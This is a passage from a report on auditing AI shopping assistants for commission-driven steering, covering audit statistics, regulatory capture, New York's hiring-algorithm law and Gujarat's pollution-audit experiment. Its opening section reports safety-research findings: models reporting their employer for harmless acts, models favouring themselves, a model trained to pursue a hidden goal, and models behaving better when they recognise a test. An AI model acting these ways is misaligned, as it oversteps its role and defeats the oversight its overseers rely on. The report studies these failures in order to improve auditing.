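By 2025 language models could audit other models. In October of that year Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this purpose. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditor model plays the user in a long conversation with the model under test. The auditor can go back several turns to try a different approach. A second model, the judge, scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery, so the researcher can read the worst ones first.

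Anthropic's first trial, which covered 14 models and 111 situations, found behaviour that few people would have thought to test for. Some models, playing an employee, tried to report their company for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets.

Petri is better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are, because its auditor changes its approach as it goes. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures one behaviour at a time. It takes a written description of the behaviour, generates many situations that might provoke it, and reports how often it occurred. One behaviour in Anthropic's first results, a model's tendency to favour itself when choosing between several models, resembles steering. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less of this bias when it reasoned for longer, because it more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge, not because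 it chose more evenly.

These tools also miss a good deal. In July 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested an auditing agent on a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of single runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many runs. Earlier that year, three out of four teams of human researchers had found it. Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, so a second version of Petri, released in January 2026, was designed to make its situations more realistic.

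All of this comes from safety research rather than research on shopping. The evidence that automated audits can detect steering comes from studies such as the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, who controlled which airline was the sponsor. An algorithmic auditor without access to ChatGPT's advertising system would face the same obstacle as a human auditor.

### How an algorithmic audit works

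Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant recommends a brand of kettle more often because the brand pays a commission. If the developer lets her software access the commission settings, the audit has six steps.

1. The software generates requests, such as "I need a quiet kettle for under £40", with varied wording, budgets and needs. A random sample of real requests is better still, because the result then applies to what people actually ask.
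2. It varies one fact. For half of the requests, chosen at random, the brand pays a commission, and for the other half it doesn't. Everything else stays the same.
3. It collects the answers and records the date, the version of the model and its settings. It counts empty or broken replies separately.
4. It scores each answer. A simple rule can tell whether the brand's kettle came first. Deciding whether the assistant described the kettle more warmly takes a judge model, and a person should check a sample of that model's scores, because it may have biases of its own.
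5. It estimates the effect by subtracting the brand's share of recommendations without the commission from its share with the commission, and calculates a margin of error.
6. It compares the estimate with the threshold in the audit criterion.

Before starting, the auditor has to decide how many requests to send. Suppose the assistant recommends the brand 20% of the time without a commission, and she wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. By convention, she accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). The standard formula for the number of requests in each half, or arm, of the test is

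n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,100.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference she is looking for, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the sample she needs.

| Rise to detect | Requests in each arm |
|---|---|
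| 20% to 30% | 290 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 |

Software has its clearest advantage here. A person would need about 180 hours to send the 2,200 requests for the second row at five minutes each, and more than two years of full-time work to send those for the last row. A program could send either set in about a day, if the developer's system allowed it.

The auditor needs fewer requests if the assistant answers consistently, because she can then run a paired test. If the commission changes 5% of the recommendations, all in the brand's favour, and nothing else changes any recommendation, about 160 pairs are enough. Most of this saving disappears if the assistant is as inconsistent as ChatGPT.

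Suppose the brand's kettle comes first in 220 of 1,100 answers without the commission and in 275 of 1,100 with it. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 8.5 points. If the criterion allows a rise of at most 1 point, the assistant fails, because the whole interval is above the limit. If it allows 3 points, the result is inconclusive, and the auditor needs more requests. Finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the assistant was within a 1-point limit, because a test of this size would usually miss a 2-point rise.

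Continuous testing also produces false alarms. An auditor who repeated this test every day on an honest assistant would find a significant difference by chance on about 18 days a year, and on about nine of those days the assistant would appear to favour the sponsor. A developer could fairly object to an automated penalty that ignored this problem. The auditor could keep the chance of even one false alarm in a year below 5% by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 365. Each day's test would then need about 3,000 requests per arm instead of 1,100, which is still a small job for a program.

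### Choosing what to explain

An algorithmic auditor with inside access can also examine how a model uses its inputs. A model may have hundreds of inputs, so the auditor has to summarise how it uses them, and the choice of what to leave out matters. Blattner and colleagues study this choice as a game between a regulator and a lender.

1. The regulator chooses a few variables, such as a borrower's record of late payments, and sets limits on how the lender's credit scores may depend on them.
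2. The lender trains any model it likes to predict who will repay. The regulator can't follow the full model and sees only a simple explanation of it, namely a linear regression of the scores on her chosen variables. That regression has to match her limits.
3. The lender uses the model to score applicants.

Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does, the lender ends up with

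score = the part covered by the explanation, as the regulator wants it + the rest, as the lender wants it.

The lender follows the regulator's rules on everything she can see and does what it prefers on everything else, so she has to choose carefully which few variables to examine.

Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator can do better with a targeted explanation, which uses the variables that best predict where the lender's preferred scores differ from hers. Many existing explanation tools instead aim for the variables that best summarise how the model behaves on average. In the paper's small example, the lender looks only at whether a borrower has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. The credit line is a good sign when the economy is healthy and a bad sign in a downturn. The lender and the regulator agree about past defaults but disagree about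 the credit line, because the regulator worries more about downturns. If past defaults accounted for more of the variation in scores, an average explanation would concentrate on them and leave the lender free to use the credit line as it pleased.

The same mistake is easy to make with steering. In the worked example, score = value + λ × commission, with λ at 0.5. If value typically varies by about $30 between products and commission by about $5, and the two are unrelated, commission accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores. An explanation could therefore describe 99% of the algorithm's behaviour and leave out the part that steers users. What the developer wants differs from what the user wants by exactly λ × commission, so a targeted explanation would use whatever best predicts commission, which might be the seller's name or its past advertising as well as the payment itself.

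Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the files to train models that predicted default within two years from 518 variables, and the rest to test them. In the first test, the lender wanted only accurate predictions, while the regulator also wanted similar scores for minority and non-minority applicants. The regulator's explanations could use only five variables. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%.

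| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no regulation | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.093 |
| Simple, five variables only | 1.8 points | 6.2 points | 0.110 |
| Complex, average explanation | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | about 0 | 4.0 points | 0.103 |

(Gaps are in favour of non-minority applicants. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repaying and what happened, so lower is better.)

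When the lender had to use a simple model that anyone could read, its predictions were the least accurate and the approval gap was larger than with either kind of explanation. The targeted explanation closed the gap almost completely, but the lender's predictions were somewhat less accurate than those of an unregulated lender.

Targeting had a much smaller advantage in a second test, in which the regulator worried about losses in a recession. The prediction error in the recession scenario was 0.178 with no regulation and about 0.156 with either kind of explanation. The data therefore support regulating complex models through explanations more strongly than they support targeting. The simulated lender also did exactly what the theory predicts and couldn't mislead the regulator about its data or its aims. In a separate assessment, Blattner's team and the research centre FinRegLab examined real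 explanation tools. Blattner told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that this work had left her team "cautiously optimistic", provided that the regulator picks the right tool.

The theory also implies that a regulator should insist on a simple model when her disagreement with the lender is harder to describe than the scores she would ideally want. The reverse is probably true for a shopping algorithm, because a list of commissions is usually much simpler than an account of which hotel suits which traveller. It therefore makes sense to allow a complex recommender and watch how it responds to commissions. This argument applies a theory about lending to shopping, and it only helps an auditor who can get the commission records.

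### When to inspect

An algorithm is finished before anyone uses it, so its developer can test how it will treat customers far more thoroughly than a shop can test a new sales assistant before her first day. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that regulators should take advantage of this. They distinguish between rules on what a company may feed into an algorithm, on the trained model, and on the results once people are using it. When to check compliance is a separate question, since a regulator could set a rule about the trained model but inspect the model only after something had gone wrong.

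They compare the options using the example of another imaginary lender. The economy is equally likely to turn out well or badly. In a quarter of cases, the lender's data show in advance that the economy will turn out badly. The lender always earns more from risky lending. The regulator also prefers risky lending, except when the data show a bad economy ahead. An inspection costs the regulator c. A bad outcome is defined as risky lending in a bad economy.

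| Regulator's approach | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 |
| Ban on using the warning in the data | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty for a bad outcome | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspection of every model before release | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

Banning the data has no effect here, because the lender would make risky loans with or without it. The heavy penalty makes the lender cautious all the time, even when risky lending would be better for both sides. Inspecting the model allows the regulator to punish the lender for bad decisions but not for bad luck. The last approach needs the fewest inspections, because the regulator has to inspect in only a quarter of cases and the threat of an inspection is enough to change what the lender does. These results depend on the example's invented numbers, however.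 Gillis and colleagues note that a lighter penalty for bad outcomes could also have made the lender cautious at the right times, but the regulator would have to know how light to make it.

A rule based only on results could go wrong in a similar way for shopping assistants. Suppose a government fined developers whenever sponsored products made up more than a certain share of recommendations. If a sponsor then released an excellent kettle, the developer would have a reason not to recommend it to the people it suited best. Testing whether the recommendation depends on the commission avoids this problem. An algorithmic auditor could continuously run cheap outside tests and request the model and the commission records only when the results looked suspicious.

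Rules about inputs still make sense, according to Gillis and colleagues, when the other kinds of rule are costly to enforce or when the disagreement is only about which information the company should use. Commissions come close to the second case, and a law could forbid a developer to give its recommender any information about them. But the recommender could still learn the effect of commissions indirectly, for example from past sales, so the auditor would have to test the trained model too.

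Gillis and colleagues describe a stress test, similar to the ones regulators use on banks, in which the regulator runs the finished model on cases she chose and the developer hasn't seen. Paired requests about kettles are one such test. A stress test shows everything the model does in a few cases, whereas an explanation shows how it treats a few variables across everyone. Gillis and colleagues think stress tests may be easier to carry out. They concede that the line between development and release can be hard to draw, since developers often try out new versions on small groups, and they don't consider how often a regulator should audit.

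### Who chooses the criterion

The main objection to algorithmic auditors is that they can't decide what counts as honest. A program can measure how far a commission shifts recommendations, but a person has to decide whether a 1% shift is acceptable, and whether an assistant that recommends the right flight but hides its sponsorship should pass. In the lending test, the lender under a targeted explanation treats the two groups almost equally in approvals, but a gap of 4 points remains in their average scores, which might also determine interest rates. Further testing can't show which measure a regulator should use.

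The Etzionis leave such choices to the political system. R Street Institute's *Experts* quotes Etzioni on who settles the values that matter most: "The legislature decides." This is difficult in practice because, according to *Society-in-the-Loop*, lawyers and ethicists can recognise a violation but can't always state their expectations in a form that engineers can use. A program can't check for "unfair" recommendations, for example, until somebody turns the law against them into a measure and a threshold. That person may be an unelected engineer, perhaps one who works for the developer.

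Supporters reply that an algorithmic auditor at least follows criteria written in advance, so a court, a competitor or a consumer group can read them, dispute them and rerun the test with a different threshold. A human inspector may weigh many impressions before approving an assistant, and may be unable to say afterwards which ones decided it.

In Li's headphone experiment, the same judge model passed every biased conversation when the criterion covered only the recommendation, and failed every one when it covered the questions. Li published both results, so a reader can see that the first criterion missed the problem. If a company had used only the first criterion and announced that its assistant had passed, an outsider could have spotted the gap only by reading the criterion and thinking of what it left out.

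The reply works better for simple rules than for judge models. "The first product named must not change when the commission moves" means much the same to every reader, but "The answer must not unduly favour a sponsor" depends on how the judge model interprets "unduly". That interpretation isn't written down, and it may change when the supplier updates the model. An auditor who wants repeatable results should use simple rules wherever they are enough, keep a fixed version of any judge model, and publish its instructions with a sample of its scores. She can keep the individual requests secret so that the developer can't prepare for them.

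The Etzionis also asked who would oversee the oversight programs, and admitted that they had no new answer. They suggested an off switch so that people would keep ultimate control over both these programs and the operational programs they oversee. An off switch would stop an auditor that had started to raise false alarms, but it would be less useful against one that wrongly passed every assistant it tested, because nobody would have a reason to press the switch.

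## How lobbying can weaken a public supervisor

A public supervisor can force a developer to open its systems, which gives the developer a reason to influence the supervisor. Economists have studied this problem for more than fifty years, mostly in transport, energy and finance. They have little evidence about AI shopping assistants, because governments have hardly begun to check whether these steer consumers. The nearest case is New York City's law on hiring software, which was narrowed from a broad bill and which the city barely enforced. Business groups lobbied to weaken it, but they were refused several of their main requests, and some of the law's problems had other causes.

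### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of consumers

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that it mainly serves them rather than the public. This is the classic account of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase.

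His reasoning depends on who finds it worthwhile to follow the issue. Suppose the algorithm from the earlier worked example steers each of 2.5 million users once a year. Each user loses $8, and the developer collects $20 per user, or $50 million in all. A user who wanted a law against this would have to discover the steering, follow the bill and write to her representative to save $8. The developer could spend $10 million on lobbyists and still keep $40 million. Together the users lose $20 million, but no single user has a reason to spend much on preventing it.

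Elections don't solve the problem, because a voter chooses a representative on dozens of issues at once. Stigler observed that a politician who refused favours to ten large industries would have all ten working to elect someone more obliging. The people harmed by each favour would not make up for this, because most of them would never notice. In return for favours, an industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as donations, fundraising and jobs for party workers. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can pay a lawyer in Congress by hiring his law firm, whereas paying a politician who is a doctor would be bribery.

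He also predicted that a powerful industry would ask for rules that keep newcomers out rather than for cash, because cash attracts newcomers who want a share of it. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The same Board later forbade airlines to bias their booking screens, but by then Congress had deregulated fares and routes, and the victims of the bias included other airlines, which had their own lobbyists.

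Stigler's best evidence comes from state weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across all the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried goods over longer distances (and so were less threatened by trucks), and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

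His other test, of whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, was weaker. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A sympathetic retrospective essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version of the argument, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that even rules that do some good can favour large companies. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, for instance, made American banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many smaller banks out.

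Stigler found that veterinarians, who have an unusually well-defined group of customers in livestock farmers, obtained licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock. Industries seem to have less success getting the regulation they want when the people who would pay for it are organised. Users of shopping assistants are not organised, but sellers could organise if they found out that an assistant was steering users away from their products by pushing those products down the list.

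### What it takes to keep a supervisor honest

In a 1986 paper on collusion in organisations, the French economist Jean Tirole modelled how an individual official decides whether to report a violation, which Stigler had said little about. In his model, a supervisor watches an agent and gathers information for a principal, such as a legislature acting for the public. The agent here is a developer, and the danger is that the developer and the supervisor make a private deal that harms the principal.

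1. The supervisor investigates and sometimes finds proof of steering. She can hide the proof, but she can't invent it.
2. If she reports it, the developer loses an amount S, its stake. It would therefore spend anything up to S to keep her quiet.
3. A dollar that the developer spends on her is usually worth less than a dollar to her. A bribe could send her to prison, and a hint about a future job may come to nothing. Later versions of the model, which Tirole developed with Jean-Jacques Laffont, allow for this loss. Call the value to her of each dollar spent k, so that k = 0.2 means 20 cents.
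4. The most she can gain by staying silent is therefore k × S. If reporting is worth R to her, in pay, promotion or professional pride, no deal can tempt her as long as

R ≥ k × S.

With a stake of $50 million and k = 0.2, reporting has to be worth at least $10 million to her. The table shows how this minimum changes.

| Developer's stake | k = 0.02 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.1 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |
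| $50 million | $1 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | $100 million | $250 million |

No government pays an inspector $10 million for a report. Most inspectors are honest anyway, presumably because few of them would consider a deal at any price. So the formula is a poor guide to what officials should earn, but it helps in comparing safeguards. A ban on working for the developer afterwards lowers k. Publishing the supervisor's test data makes concealment riskier. If somebody else would expose the inspector with probability p, and she would then lose F, the condition becomes R + p × F ≥ k × S. If she has a 50% chance of losing a career worth $3 million to her, the required reward falls from $10 million to $8.5 million.

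The formula also shows a drawback of heavy fines. If a report would cost the developer a $50 million fine on top of its $50 million in commissions, its stake doubles, and so does the reward needed to keep the supervisor honest. The larger fine may still be worthwhile because it discourages steering, but the safeguards around the supervisor must then be stronger too.

The model's most questionable assumption is that its principal wants what is best for society. Pflüger (2020), in *Soft regulatory capture*, a master's thesis that reviews this literature, notes that models of capture often assume this, whereas in Stigler's theory politicians want votes and money. If Stigler is right, the developer can lobby the legislators who decide the supervisor's powers and budget instead of influencing the supervisor herself.

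### Influence without bribes

Influence in the model resembles a purchase, but most influence on regulators is probably less direct. Pflüger reports that evidence of bribery is fairly scarce. A bribe also requires each side to trust the other, since no court would enforce the bargain. There is less evidence for the "revolving door", in which officials favour companies that may later hire them, than its fame suggests. Jobs are still an obvious legal way to reward a cooperative official, though.

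Pflüger's thesis extends a different explanation, the "soft capture" model of the economists Per Agrell and Axel Gautier, in which the company produces information and the regulator passes it on to the principal. The company gets a favourable account of itself, the regulator avoids the work of finding out independently, and neither has to pay the other. A supervisor of shopping assistants could easily end up in this position. If her small team needed three months to run new paired tests, and the developer offered her a finished report on its own, she might accept it even if she expected no reward. The size of the developer's stake would hardly affect her choice, so rules against bribes and job offers wouldn't help. She would need staff and direct access to the system.

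An industry can also persuade legislators to cut an agency's funding, which leaves the agency more dependent on information from companies. It can lobby over the drafting of standards too, because whoever writes the audit criterion decides what counts as a violation. If the criterion is weak, even an honest, well-paid supervisor who enforces it will approve the same assistants as one captured by the industry.

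### How New York's hiring law became narrower

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to New York City's Local Law 144, reports that the law made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers job applicants rather than shoppers, but its history is unusually well documented.

Laurie Cumbo and Alicka Ampry-Samuel introduced the original bill in the city council in 2020. According to VICE's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms* (2023), it would have required software developers to test their tools before selling them, with tests covering every protected group, including disabled and older people. After more than a year without action, a revised bill appeared on 9 November 2021, and the council passed it the next day at the urging of Mayor Bill de Blasio. This version put the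 duty on employers and covered only race, ethnicity and sex.

The law applied to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to define that phrase.

| Stage | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 2020 bill | Developers test before sale, for all protected groups |
| November 2021 law | Employers commission yearly audits, for race, ethnicity and sex |
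| September 2022 draft rule | Only tools that are the sole factor, outweigh every other factor, or "overrule or modify" another conclusion |
| December 2022 draft rule | The same, without "or modify" |
| April 2023 final rule | The December tests, with a wider definition of machine learning |

The second test exempts many tools from audit. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to a candidate's software score, 40% to an interview and 20% to references. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit. It would need one if it gave 45% to the score and 35% to the interview. The research institute Data & Society objected, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, that most of these tools sort candidates into a pool from which people then choose, so most of the applicants they score would go unprotected. In a letter included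 in the DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every tool as one factor among many.

A similar test, under which a rule applied only when commission outweighed every other factor, would not prevent steering. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, option B scores 102, with 92 from its value to the user and 10 from the commission. The rule would exempt this algorithm because the commission is only about a tenth of the score, even though it decides the outcome.

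### What the business groups asked for and got

The Partnership for New York City, whose members include IBM, Citi and Pfizer, wanted the audit requirement removed. In November 2022 its chief executive, Kathryn Wylde, asked groups that had campaigned for the law to support this change. She said council members wanted some sign that the law's supporters could accept the change.

Some of her reasons were good. There was no agreed method for a bias audit, so employers couldn't know whether they were complying. Applicants also don't have to state their race, so an audit would cover only those who did. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology accepted that a single method would be hard to find, but thought auditors could already examine what a tool screened for and whether the job required it.

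The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the DCWP to drop the second and third tests, so that the rules would cover only tools that made the decision alone. It also wanted to let employers use auditors from their own staff who had not developed or used the tool. It argued, among other things, that no universal standards existed for outside auditors. But none existed for inside auditors either, so this is a weak reason to prefer them.

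The city refused these requests and kept the audit, the independent auditor and all three tests. It also widened the rule's definition of the software it covers by dropping a requirement that would have excluded software whose makers had not refined it in certain technical ways (the law firm Mintz, 2023). Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023) lists this wider definition among the most significant changes in the final version.

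The evidence that lobbying narrowed the law is mixed. The DCWP deleted "or modify" after a round of comments, and the deletion helped employers, but the comments don't show why the DCWP made the change. Wylde complained that the council had passed the 2021 law without consulting employers. The duty may also have been moved away from developers for a reason unrelated to lobbying, since a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

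Some lobbying also made the rule clearer. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, pointed out that the draft didn't say what data an auditor should use for a tool with no track record. A supervisor who refused to hear from industry would miss problems like this.

### How few employers published an audit

Employers had to comply from July 2023. That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had published an audit.

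These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which of these employers should have complied, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

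The published audits were also suspiciously good. American employment lawyers often use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits fell below that level. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Those employers may have had sound legal reasons for doing so. Breaking the city's law costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation, while publishing evidence of discrimination could invite a much more expensive lawsuit.

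The journalist and AI expert Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an association for human resources managers, that the law is "absolutely toothless." SHRM also reported that the law's scope had changed late in the drafting.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 a review by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints from the public, but when the state's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75%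 of the calls never reached the DCWP.

An industry that had captured its supervisor would benefit from these results, but misdirected telephone calls and an unused workbook look more like neglect. Outsiders can find it hard to tell neglect from capture, and lobbying may cause both if it has kept an agency's budget or powers small. A complaint system would work even worse for steering, because shoppers rarely notice it.

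The review also shows one advantage of public supervision. A second public body was able to inspect the first, repeat its work on the same 32 companies and publish how the results differed. The DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking for demonstrations of the hiring tools.

### Lobbying on AI rules in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have quickly expanded their political operations. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Election spending is far larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers say that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation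 and help China. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Both groups try to influence who gets elected, so they act on the principal in Tirole's model, not the supervisor. They also disagree about regulation, which doesn't fit Stigler's picture of an industry with a single interest. When developers want different rules, legislators can hear both cases and learn from the dispute. However, developers that sell advertising might well agree with one another about steering, and neither group was set up to deal with it.

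The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of AB 1405, one of the audit laws of 2026, because there were no agreed standards. Wylde and the U.S. Chamber had given nearly the same reason in New York. The objection has some merit, but it could delay any audit law indefinitely, because companies have little reason to agree on standards until a law requires audits. SB 813, for which Fathom campaigned in 2025, partly answers this objection with working groups on standards. Engineers from AI companies will sit in those groups, so the industry will help write the standards.

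The FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside assessments of AI developers is the first such federal requirement OpenAI has backed, according to CBS News. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, says AI could speed up the development of medicines and help solve scientific problems, but that its risks "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". He wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, and he wants leading developers to work together on industry standards.

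### Who writes the European standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail for high-risk systems to standards written by two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee's membership in January 2025 and found that 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society groups.

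Companies can fairly reply that they employ most of the engineers who know how these systems work, and that standards written without them might be impossible to follow. National standards bodies also cast the formal votes, so a headcount doesn't measure who controls the result. But committee work takes years, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a small consumer group often can't. The committee may then hear much more about the burden a requirement would put on developers than about the harm others would face without it. This kind of soft capture requires no bad faith from anyone on the committee.

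The high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring and credit, but usually not ordinary shopping assistants. If the EU later set a standard for steering in the same way, the committee might have to decide whether payment may change 1% or 5% of recommendations, and whether the test should include the questions an assistant asks first. Few people would hear about either decision.

### What a company's support for a law can tell us

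We can't safely infer capture from a company's support for regulation, or infer from its opposition that the law would work. OpenAI may support federal audits because it expects to shape them, but it may also believe that they are needed, or prefer one national law to fifty different ones. Industry support doesn't make a rule's other supporters insincere. Joseph Miller, who founded PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, also told CBS News that the government has to take the lead, and he has no product to protect. Economists call such coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle.

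Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the three explanations.

| Evidence | Capture | Agreement | Wish for uniform rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the company requests | Weaker criteria, or costs that fall mainly on rivals | Clearer or stricter criteria | Federal law that overrides state law |
| Reaction if Congress lets states keep their own audit laws | Depends on who shapes the federal audit | Support continues | Support fades |
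| Conduct before the law applies | Few changes | Accepts similar audits voluntarily | Could go either way |
| Reaction to a bad audit | Lobbies against the auditor or the rule | Fixes the fault | Complies if the rule is the same everywhere |

A researcher would learn more from private submissions to legislators than from public statements, especially if they could compare the submissions with successive drafts. The New York comments partly allow this comparison.

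The evidence about OpenAI's motives is mixed so far. It had already supported some state laws, which counts against the idea that it only wants to escape them. Its promise to admit outside evaluators is consistent with genuine agreement, but it has yet to show how it would treat an unwelcome finding. The FRONTIER Act exempts smaller companies, so the audit requirement is a poor way to keep newcomers out, contrary to what Stigler would predict. But if leading developers wrote industry standards together, they could make them lenient. The clauses that OpenAI declines to endorse would be informative, particularly if they concern penalties or the government's power to replace an auditor.

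None of these positions shows how developers would respond to an audit of their shopping advice, because a developer can support audits of catastrophic risk without threatening its advertising income. A harder test of OpenAI's support would be a proposal to let a public supervisor switch sponsorships on and off in ChatGPT and publish how often the answers changed.

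## What changes when the audited company picks and pays the auditor

An understaffed public supervisor will probably leave much of the testing to private firms, and both Illinois and the EU let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. An auditor who wants repeat business then has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where economists changed who picked and paid factories' pollution auditors and measured how often the auditors' reports were false. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on auditors of AI systems.

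### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court created India's first system of third-party environmental audits, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Every year, each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

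The court had thought about conflicts of interest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

These safeguards did not work, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, some auditors were presumably making up their readings. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), manufacturers asked the court to scrap the system, complaining that the board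 had never used the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to use them.

### The experiment

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the board to randomly assign 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, to a new four-part audit system. The other 240 stayed under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

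1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees ($900). That covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
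4. In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The difference was clearest for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did.

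| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The clustering in the first row is also a warning sign, because an auditor inventing a number has reason to choose a narrow pass, which attracts less attention than a spotless result. If a law allowed payment to change up to 1% of a shopping assistant's recommendations, and most audits reported between 0.75% and 1%, a supervisor should be suspicious.

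Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had picked it. So the new system can't have worked just by attracting more honest firms. Licensing also looks like a weak safeguard on its own, because all of these firms held the same certificate.

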